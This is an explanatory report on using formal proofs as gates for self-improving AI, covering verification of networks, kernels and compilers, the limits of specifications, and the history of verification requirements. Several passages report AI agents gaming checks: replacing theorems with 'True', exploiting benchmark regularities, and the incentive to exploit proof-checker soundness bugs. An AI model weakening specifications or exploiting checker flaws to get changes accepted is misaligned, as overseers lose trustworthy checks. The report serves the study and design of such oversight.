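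Early tools took from seconds to days on such problems and left some unfinished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. A gate could easily run this check on every update. The check would also be useful, since the 47 refuted properties show that these networks break some of the rules people wrote for them.

Some properties cover a controller's entire range of operation. In one group of problems in the competition, the task is to determine whether a system that starts in a safe state always stays safe. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving that the system stays safe in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights, and the guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the machine they control.

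### Run-time shields

For larger networks, developers can instead prove properties of the software around the network. A run-time shield is a small program that checks each action the network outputs and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Only the shield needs a proof, so developers can update the network without a new proof.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A network proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The car would cover 10.25 metres, reach 21 metres per second and then need 44.1 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows the action only if the road is clear for at least 54.4 metres, and otherwise brakes. If the car starts with enough room to stop, this rule ensures that it always has enough, whatever the network proposes.

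The shield reduces performance by blocking some safe actions. If the car can really brake at 8 metres per second squared, 37.8 metres is enough to stop, so the shield is too cautious whenever the clear distance is between 37.8 metres and the longer distance the shield requires. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure the distance correctly, which often depends on another neural network. And a shield needs a rule that a program can check, which is easy to write for stopping distances but very hard to write for whether a written answer is misleading.

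### Training code

Training code has a better specification than the network it produces. It repeatedly calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, and mathematics defines exactly what the gradient should be. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a training system in Lean, and proved that its gradient estimates, which involve random sampling, are correct on average. When they trained an image model with it, performance was comparable to that of TensorFlow, a standard unverified system, so verification caused little visible loss of performance. However, the proof assumes that computers do arithmetic exactly, without rounding.

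*TorchLean* (2026) extends this approach. It defines networks in Lean, includes a verified method for calculating gradients, and can check certificates from bound-propagation tools. It also models limited-precision arithmetic. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

A proof gate could use such systems to check that a faster training routine calculates the same gradients before accepting it. This would prevent a class of bugs that are hard to notice, because a network trained with slightly wrong gradients often still learns something. But correct training code can produce a network with any behaviour, depending on the data and the training objective.

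### Which updates to a language model could pass

Changes to the code that runs a large language model are the best candidates for a proof gate today. If a faster routine is meant to perform the same calculation, the old version serves as the specification, as in verified compilers. Rounding complicates this, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. The specification must either fix the order, which rules out some optimisations, or allow a small error.

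Changes to the software that limits what a model can do could also pass. For example, a developer can prove that no tool call reaches a file outside a permitted folder, whatever text the model produces. Small filters could pass too. In the competition, two tools settled all 1,080 problems about classifiers with 4,000 weights that recognise certain kinds of user request, such as medical questions, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. Each property covers a range of numerical representations of a sentence, but there is no proof for the larger language model that produces them.

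Cryptographic proofs can establish which model produced an answer. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which proves in under 25 seconds that GPT-2 carried out a calculation as stated. With such a proof, a gate could confirm that a server runs the approved weights. zkGPT does not yet cover training or long outputs, and it doesn't show that the answer is good.

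Changes to the weights themselves almost never qualify. The attention mechanism in transformers multiplies parts of the input by each other, so it has no global Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against input changes comparable in size to those certified for other image networks. Scrivens's method can accept very small weight changes, but its results for language models rest on estimated constants and a narrow definition of safety. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still lists the black-box nature of language models as a fundamental obstacle to certifying them.

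One trivial exception is that a developer can run the old and new weights on a fixed list of questions, record every step, and so prove that the new weights score higher. The proof would be valid, but it would establish only what a test gate already measures.

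## What proofs cost to write, by people and by AI

Few developers have used a proof gate, even for ordinary code, where it is most practical. The main reason is the labour involved. Specialists needed years to prove a medium-sized program correct, and they had to repair the proof whenever someone changed the program. In 2026 AI agents took over most of the proof writing, so the remaining delay comes from other parts of the process.

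### seL4 and CompCert

In 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years, while proving it correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of the kernel required 23 lines of proof and half a working day of proof work.

About nine of the 20 person-years spent on the seL4 proof went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Gerwin Klein's team expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take about six person-years.

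CompCert also took about six person-years. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Its developers had an easier starting point than the seL4 team because they wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language and could reason about it directly, while the seL4 team had to reason about C code that manipulates memory through pointers.

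Companies also needed a lot of specialist time to verify much smaller programs. Verifying a few thousand lines of the highly optimised code covered in *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) usually took months of work.

### Changing proved code

A self-improving system needs the first proof only once, but it has to update the proof in every round. In 2009, Klein's team reported how much work such updates had taken for the seL4 kernel. Optimisations that left the kernel's behaviour unchanged were easy to re-verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and up to a week to prove. Letting programs give one-time permission to reply to a message affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

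The difference comes from invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. If a kernel has 50 operations and 100 invariants, its proof contains 5,000 small theorems, one for each pair. A faster version of one operation affects at most 100 of them. A change to ten invariants affects 500, and it may also break proofs elsewhere that relied on the old versions. The reply permissions broke several invariants about how the kernel creates and deletes permissions, so the team had to prove the new versions for the whole kernel.

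If people write the proofs, a proof gate could therefore make even a simple new feature take about six times as long. These delays compound, and they depend on the kind of change. A system under such a gate can keep tuning its existing design with little extra effort, but a redesign may take years to approve.

### The first AI-written proofs

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code, an early AI agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage its work closely.

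An experiment by Paraskevopoulou compares people and AI fairly directly. CertiRocq, a verified compiler for the Rocq language, has two alternative passes that rewrite a program into a simpler form. Human experts had proved one correct over several months, in 4,200 lines. Claude Code proved the other in 94.5 hours, in about 6,000 lines, with human guidance but no proof code written by a person. The agent used the experts' proof as a template, so its result also depended on some of their work. The comparison is still encouraging for a self-improving system, since most of the changes such a system makes resemble something it has already proved.

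### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem applied AI to existing software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes random data to a library and checks for crashes.

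Random testing can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Eight-byte inputs alone number about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take over 580,000 years. The researchers therefore turned each fuzz test into a theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

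This method avoids much of the work of writing specifications, because the fuzz tests already existed and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project completed no-crash proofs for 239 tests in a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. That is 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof.

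Trying to prove the theorems also exposed bugs. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the 239 proofs therefore apply to repaired versions of the code. Claude could not prove some other tests, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. Because the 239 proofs include only successes, they don't show how often a proof gate would have rejected sound code.

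The guarantee also covers only the parts of a library that the fuzz test reaches. It assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux, and it leaves out hardware faults. The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86, which most servers and desktop computers use.

x86 has a far more complicated instruction set, which makes it harder to describe in logic. But the gap may close soon. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux, which two security companies produced by combining AI models with expert guidance.

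AI can also prove stronger properties than "does not crash". According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

### A kernel and a messaging app

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Like the no-crash proofs, their proof is about the compiled program. It covers eight processor cores running at once, interrupts, disk access and power failures at any moment.

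Under one of their theorems, if a user types "echo hello world" after the computer starts, the system can output only "hello world", apart from a few permitted error messages. This short statement depends on almost everything the kernel does, because a mistake in memory management or in switching between programs could corrupt the output. The theorem does not guarantee that any output appears, so the researchers ran the system in an emulator to confirm that it does.

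The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. The whole project took 102 days, including developing the method. If both researchers worked on it every day, that is about 15 minutes of human time per line of the kernel, compared with about four hours for seL4. The seL4 proof covers a fuller description of its kernel's behaviour, so the real saving may be less than sixteenfold.

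The 15 minutes were also experts' time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, though they did not have to read the proofs. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The xv6 project also bears on speed. Klein's team designed seL4 with its proof in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with xv6, which wasn't designed that way, fixed 11 bugs, made a few minor changes and otherwise verified the kernel as it was. Like the seL4 developers, they could compile it with GCC without trusting GCC, in their case because the proof applies directly to the compiled instructions. Code from any optimising compiler, or handwritten machine code, could pass a proof gate in the same way.

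Google DeepMind took the same approach with Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that agents in the AlphaProof Code system verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million for the whole study. The proof covers a small program that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages, but not the rest of Signal's library.

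The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, such as the specification and the model of the processor. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read them in 130 hours. Reading 6.5 million lines at the same rate would take about 16 years of full-time work.

### Why the line counts are hard to compare

Verification seems to have become far less efficient by the usual measure, lines of proof per line of code. For cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, Claude wrote about 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C.

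| Program | What the proof is about | Lines of proof | Per line of source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Source code | – | 8 |
| seL4 (2009) | Source code | 200,000 | 23 |
| xv6 (2026) | Machine code | 1.6 million | 240 |
| cJSON (2026) | Machine code | 630,000 | 1,600 |

Much of the increase comes from working with machine code. Suppose a C program reads an item from a list and adds 1 to it. A proof about the source code treats this as a single step and has to show that the item exists. On RISC-V, the same step may take four instructions, which convert the item's position into a distance in bytes, add the list's address, load the value and add 1. For each instruction, the proof must show that the processor fetches the right instruction from memory and that every other register still holds what later steps need. This extra work removes the need to trust the compiler.

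The cJSON figure is also distorted because the proof covers more than the 391 lines of C. The programs in Anthropic's project contain their own copies of whatever they use from the standard C library, and the proof has to cover that code too. At xv6's rate of 1.3 instructions per line, 391 lines would give only about 500 instructions, but OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. xv6 has less proof per line of C but more per instruction, at 183 lines compared with about 33 for OpenNET's example. A kernel with eight cores and interrupts is much harder to reason about than a single-threaded program, and the xv6 theorems also cover more than the absence of crashes.

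The length of a proof depends on who wrote it and in which language, even when the theorem is the same. CompCert more than doubled in length when agents moved it from Rocq to Lean, while Chen's system shortened other Lean proofs by about three-quarters. People keep proofs short because they have to write and maintain them. An agent has less reason to keep them short, so a proof's line count no longer indicates how much labour it took.

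### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Kleppmann argued that for most systems, the expected loss from bugs was smaller than the cost of proving there were none. Kleppmann expected AI to make proofs vastly cheaper and proof writing to become fully automatic within a few years.

If labour cost a hypothetical $100 an hour, proving a 10,000-line program would cost $4 million at seL4's rate of four hours a line, but $250,000 plus computing at xv6's rate of 15 minutes a line. A company that expected to lose $1 million to bugs would pay for the proof only at the xv6 rate.

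The part of the prediction about cost has held up well. Within a year, agents had verified a kernel and parts of more than a hundred libraries. The hardest projects are still not fully automated, as the detailed guidance for xv6 shows. These results also don't yet show that verification is mainstream, because AI companies and leading researchers produced them, and ordinary software teams may have neither the computing budget nor the expertise.

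Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that this has happened.

### How much a proof still slows each round

Agents still need a lot of computing to write proofs. The CompCert port used 83.5 billion tokens, more than 200,000 for every line of Lean in the finished version. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $84,000. Six person-years of specialist labour would cost far more, but a rival that only runs tests does not have to pay for proofs at all.

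Checking proofs also takes time, and better AI does not automatically shorten that time. Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes to write and test a change, 20 to repair the proof and 10 for the proof assistant to check everything. It completes 36 rounds a day, compared with 144 if it skips the proof steps. With a better model that repairs proofs ten times as fast, it would complete 65. Even if repairs took no time, it would complete only 72, half the rate without proofs.

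Developers can recover some of this time by checking only the proofs that a change affects, or by letting the agent start on its next change before the check has finished. But the second method wastes work when a proof fails. If each change has a 90% chance of passing, five in a row will pass only 59% of the time.

Proofs about machine code also break more easily. The xv6 theorem applies to one compiled file. A small edit to the source, or a new version of GCC, can move functions to new addresses and change which registers the compiler uses. The agent then has to repair proofs about code whose behavior has not changed. Proofs about source code avoid this problem, but developers must trust the compiler or use a verified one.

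Repairing a proof is usually easier for an AI than writing the first one, because most of the old argument still works. The SymCrypt team at Microsoft, which verifies Rust code without requiring engineers to write it in a special style, uses Claude to repair proofs as the code changes. According to Lean FRO, the team now verifies code faster than it can write it. If so, proofs no longer limit the pace of that project, but its programmers are people, and proofs could still slow down an AI that writes code much faster.

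The 24-hour CompCert campaigns are closer to a self-improving loop. They had no control run without the proof requirement, so the exact delay it adds is unknown. But at GPT-6 Astra's pace of one proved version every 14 minutes, the requirement adds minutes or hours to a round. Klein's team, by comparison, needed days for a simple feature and a year for an awkward one.

The delay therefore still compounds, though much more slowly than when people wrote the proofs. It should be smallest for optimisations that preserve a program's behaviour, and largest for changes that alter invariants throughout the program or need a new specification. A developer can also require proofs only for the parts where a mistake would do the most damage, and rely on tests for changes to the rest of the system.

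## What a proof leaves out: specifications and trusted parts

AI agents have made proofs much quicker to write, but a proof gate can guide improvement only where someone has specified what counts as acceptable. Some changes already have a complete specification. For others, the specification covers only part of what users want, and for many of the most valuable changes, nobody knows how to write one.

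### Which changes have a specification

The easiest change to specify is one that makes a program faster without altering its results. Databases are an example, because the query language SQL already defines which answers are right. In *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V*, Lao and Trummer (2026) had AI agents write database engines along with proofs that every answer the engines return is one SQL permits.

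Engines built for 28 known query types ran on average 22 to 61 times as fast as the established engines DuckDB and Umbra. A general engine, which accepts any query in the supported part of SQL, was 1.27 to 3.4 times as fast. Producing all of them cost about $3,500. The agents saved effort by trying out designs without proofs and proving only the fastest. Their specialised engines also beat those of an earlier AI system that relied on tests and returned wrong answers for 16 of the 28 query types.

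Even here, the specification needs care. Suppose a table lists Ann with a salary of 50 and Bo and Cy with 40 each, and a query asks for the two highest earners. SQL allows either Ann and Bo or Ann and Cy. If the specification required the old engine's exact answer, the gate would reject a faster engine that reads the rows in a different order. Lao and Trummer therefore specify the full set of permitted answers. An ordinary program generates this specification before the agents start, and the agents cannot edit it, because they could otherwise make their proofs easier by weakening it.

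The specification covers the answers but not the speed. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent that read the published code, gives an example from one of the benchmarks, which numbers its customers 1, 2, 3 and so on. To find customer *k*, the code for one query checks row *k* − 1 first and searches the whole table if the right customer isn't there. This gives correct answers for every database, but it is fast only for databases numbered like the benchmark. According to the post, Lao has since narrowed the performance claim to beating an untuned general engine on a specific target.

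Other changes have only a partial specification, such as the no-crash theorems for open-source libraries. A library that did nothing would never crash, so a gate with this specification can block some harmful changes but cannot establish whether a change is an improvement. Better judgement and more helpful answers have no specification at all.

| Change | What a proof can establish | What tests or people must judge |
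|---|---|---|
| Faster code with the same output | Every answer is still right | Whether it is faster in real use |
| New feature in a library | The library does not crash | Whether the feature does what users want |
| New weights for a language model | Almost nothing about the quality of its answers | Whether the answers are better |

Most of the capability gain from one AI model to the next comes from new weights, so it belongs in the bottom row. The new tools and working methods of the Darwin Gödel Machine had no specification either. Faster code contributes, because a laboratory that doubles the speed of its training software can run more experiments on the same computers. But the resulting capability gains still come through new weights, which a proof gate cannot check.

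### Requirements nobody wrote down

People often leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention. The agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing data exploited such an omission. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark used predictable values, so the agent's program calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up.

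A one-line specification would have ruled this out by requiring that, after a user stores the value *v* under the key *k*, reading *k* returns *v* until someone changes it. A proof has to cover every possible *v*, including values that no formula predicts. But someone has to write that line first, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought of it.

Some requirements become clear only in use. In another of their examples, a company realises that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has issued one. A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the system's environment. For example, a proof that data survives a power failure may assume that the disk has saved everything it reports as saved, but some disks report data as saved before it is.

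### Theorems that prove too little

A specification can lose its content when AI agents write it. After agents translated CompCert's theorems from Rocq into Lean, the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that had been replaced with just "True". In Lean, "True" is a valid statement with a trivial proof, so the files compiled without errors. Wang and colleagues' reviewing agents found the problem only by comparing the translations with the originals.

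The opposite mistake was easier to notice. A theorem about floating-point numbers lost two assumptions about the number format, which made it false. Agents working on the proof found a counterexample, a tiny format in which 1 is below the limit of 2 but fails the test for fitting into the format, and restored the assumptions. Trying to prove a theorem can expose a statement that is too strong, because such a statement is often false, but not one that is too weak, because weakening a statement only makes it easier to prove.

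Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a wrong statement becomes provable. Researchers deliberately gave an AI tool a false claim: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). The tool wrote the claim in Lean but required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the Lean version of the false claim has a valid proof.

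Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% preserved the meaning. A second AI model can catch some of these errors, but in another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications.

### Checks for AI-written Lean

Mathematicians now face these problems on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's project to bring Lean to mathematicians, recommends several checks before anyone relies on such code.

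Most importantly, a Lean proof doesn't show that the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A translation that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did.

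Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the definitions carefully, and he considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that they are right. The proof is evidence because many mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false, but it cannot rule out mistakes that made the theorem weaker.

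Reviewers should also compile the code themselves, using a sandbox because unknown code might delete their files. When Anthropic sent Buzzard its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could not confirm that the code compiled until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Comparator, Lean's tool for checking an AI's theorem against a trusted copy, automates part of the review. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the reviewer also lists the permitted axioms, which stops the AI from assuming what it was supposed to prove. A self-improving system could run these checks in every round, but people would have to review the theorem once, and again whenever a change requires a new one.

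### Bugs next to the proved code

Even a good specification covers only part of the software that runs. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a random-program generator, to test CompCert and found no wrong translations in its proved passes. According to Lao and Trummer, the same study led to reports of 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM.

The bugs that Yang's team found in CompCert were in parts without proofs. Some were in the front end, which reads the C source. Another came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. For functions with a lot of local data, CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but that instruction can only hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The description left out this limit, so the proof still succeeded. In this case the assembler, which turns assembly into machine code, rejected the instruction.

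lean-zip, the compression library that agents made faster than a Rust rival, had bugs in similar places. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked it for a weekend with fuzzing tools. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on hearing that the code was proved. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two other bugs.

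The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. It stores sizes as 64-bit numbers, so if *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads the file into a block of 23 bytes and overwrites whatever lies beyond it. A ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger this if it listed an item as having the maximum size. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the flaw, so other proved programs were exposed too.

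The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files. Nobody had proved anything about this code. It reserved the amount of memory specified in the file without checking that figure against the file's actual size, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

### Bugs in the checker

An error in the checker is worse, because it can make every proof worthless. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI help, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

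The bug concerned data types defined in terms of other data types. Such a type can have a parameter that its definition never uses, and the kernel did not fully check what a proof supplied for that parameter. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator offered no protection because it relies on the same kernel. An independent kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had only just fixed.

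Several similar problems came to light in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though Comparator stopped that one. The Lean Language Reference notes that nanoda, as well as Lean, accepted a false proof that relied on another kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean accepted a nonsensical proof because of a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of a text.

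These cases matter for self-improving systems because AI models helped find several of the bugs. An AI whose changes must pass a proof gate gains from any flaw that gets them accepted. A proof of "False" would let it get any change accepted, whereas a flaw in a test gate may let through only one kind of bad change.

Developers can reduce this risk by using several independent checkers and by storing accepted proofs so they can recheck them all after a repair. They can also verify the checker, as Cai and colleagues did for eBPF. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a similar effort for Lean that exposed a soundness bug before it had covered the whole kernel.

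### Can anyone specify safety for a whole AI system?

Some researchers want proofs that cover an AI system's effects in the world as well as its code. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that such proofs are the only reliable way to control AI that is more intelligent than people, because even that AI can't do what is mathematically impossible. They proposed using AI to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code that a checker can verify, and running that code on hardware that won't run code without a proof.

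*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a general scheme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how generators, lines and demand respond to its commands. The specification might limit the probability of a blackout to one in a million per year.

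Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model, and that models of the physical world are only approximate. To prove that a new molecule will harm nobody, researchers would need a detailed model of human biology and measurements of the people exposed to it, and they have neither. A buyer also can't confirm from the proof alone that a machine matches its description, so someone has to inspect the machine repeatedly. Social harms such as manipulation are even harder to specify, because people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

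Krentsel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ordinary software. Confirming that a specification matches what people want would require knowing how those people would judge every situation that could arise. An AI trained to predict those judgements might match all the recorded ones and still predict a new one incorrectly.

One answer supporters give is to build uncertainty into the model and prove a limit on the probability of harm, rather than prove that no harm will occur. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes limiting how likely an AI system is to cause harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann also describes run-time monitors that compare observations with the model, and a backup controller that takes over when something goes wrong. These safeguards help with a power grid, where operators can often act before a fault spreads, but not with harm that nobody notices until it is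 irreversible.

A proved limit is also only as reliable as the model it is based on. Suppose a proof limits the probability of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof doesn't cover that case, so the overall probability of disaster could be as high as about 1%. Improving the model could lower this figure much more than strengthening the proof would.

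Another answer is to prove narrower properties that prevent many harms, for instance that an attacker cannot take over a computer. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which systems with verified components, including a piloted helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. This is good evidence for verified software, but it does not answer Dickson's objection to broader guarantees.

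Structure and Guarantees, a blog by one of the researchers behind Fiat-Crypto, argues more optimistically that proofs could speed up the search for better AI agents, because a quick proof check can cover every situation an agent might face, while a test covers only a few. CryptOpt already finds faster cryptographic code this way. But the blog concedes that defining safety for powerful agents is very challenging, and that proving the wrong rule could leave people worse off by giving them false confidence.

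### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and transport under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's actions against a world model and a specification.

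In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI, and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

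Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The stated reasons for the change are the pace of AI and the lack of agreement, not a finding that world models cannot work. Still, the change moves the programme towards problems that are much easier to specify.

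ARIA still funds research on the harder problems of how to model systems that combine software, physical processes and neural networks, and how people who disagree about acceptable risks could settle on a specification. Much of the work comes before any proof. In an earlier ARIA project on medicine supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its models.

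In its 2026 funding call, which closed on 1 July, ARIA sought teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical systems now possible. It also sought teams to attack such systems, which could expose flaws in the specifications and trusted parts that the proofs do not cover.

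## Whether buyers and regulators have paid for verification

ARIA can pay teams to build verified systems, but it cannot make anyone buy them. A company that skips verification can often sell sooner and charge less. If buyers always prefer its product, competition will weaken any requirement to verify. This is roughly what happened to two requirements that the US Department of Defense set in the 1980s. But chip and aircraft makers have verified parts of their products for decades.

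### The Orange Book

By the 1970s the US military wanted computers that could hold secret files and also serve users without clearance to read them. In 1983 the Department of Defense published a standard for judging commercial systems, known as the Orange Book. Vendors submitted products to a centre at the National Security Agency, where evaluators assigned each one a class. The top class, A1, required a formal proof that the system's design matched a mathematical model of security. In the usual model, no program could copy secret data to a place where a user without clearance could read it.

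The proof requirement shrank before the standard came out. Earlier drafts had a higher class, A2, which also required proofs about the code, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The published version treated such proofs only as a future possibility. At the time, a trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

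Few products reached even the remaining upper classes. Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998, which count new versions of the same product separately, add up to 76 evaluations:

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records who did what | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels classified data and restricts its flow | 28 |
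| B2 | The design follows a documented security model | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument links the design to the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal proof links the design to the model | 4 |

The government paid its evaluators, but vendors had to pay to develop and document their products. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company did no more formal work. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991, seven years after development began, and the evaluation alone took five years.

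Vendors also found it hard to predict what evaluators would demand. A forum entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators asked for detailed design documents even in the lower evaluation classes, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers did not use.

### Digital's cancelled kernel

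Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, began planning a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. It had a working prototype in 1984 and started full tests with outside users in late 1989. The developers were confident that the kernel could reach A1, but Lipner, the responsible manager, decided that it would not sell well enough, and Digital cancelled it in 1990.

By then the computers it was meant for were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest models. The kernel didn't support Ethernet, the standard office network, and many customers were replacing large shared machines with workstations. Fixing these problems would have meant spending more on a product with few likely buyers. Export controls would have made it hard to sell the kernel even to allied governments. It is unclear how much of the delay came from formal work, since the team never finished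 the formal specification.

Meanwhile, rivals sold newer systems with ratings of C2 or B1, or with no rating at all. Government agencies often asked for strong security when they invited bids, then relaxed the requirement and bought something cheaper and more modern. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner notes that agencies could easily comply because most vendors were already submitting their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation. Class A1 stayed in the standard, but the requirement buyers applied in practice no longer included a proof.

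Competition was only part of the reason. Many customers also did not want the property that A1 systems were verified to have. Banks worried more about someone altering their data than about someone reading it. In a naval experiment with secure email, a system based on the usual security model was almost unusable. Developers could make such systems practical by exempting some programs from the model, but each exemption weakened the guarantee. Then the Cold War ended and defence budgets fell.

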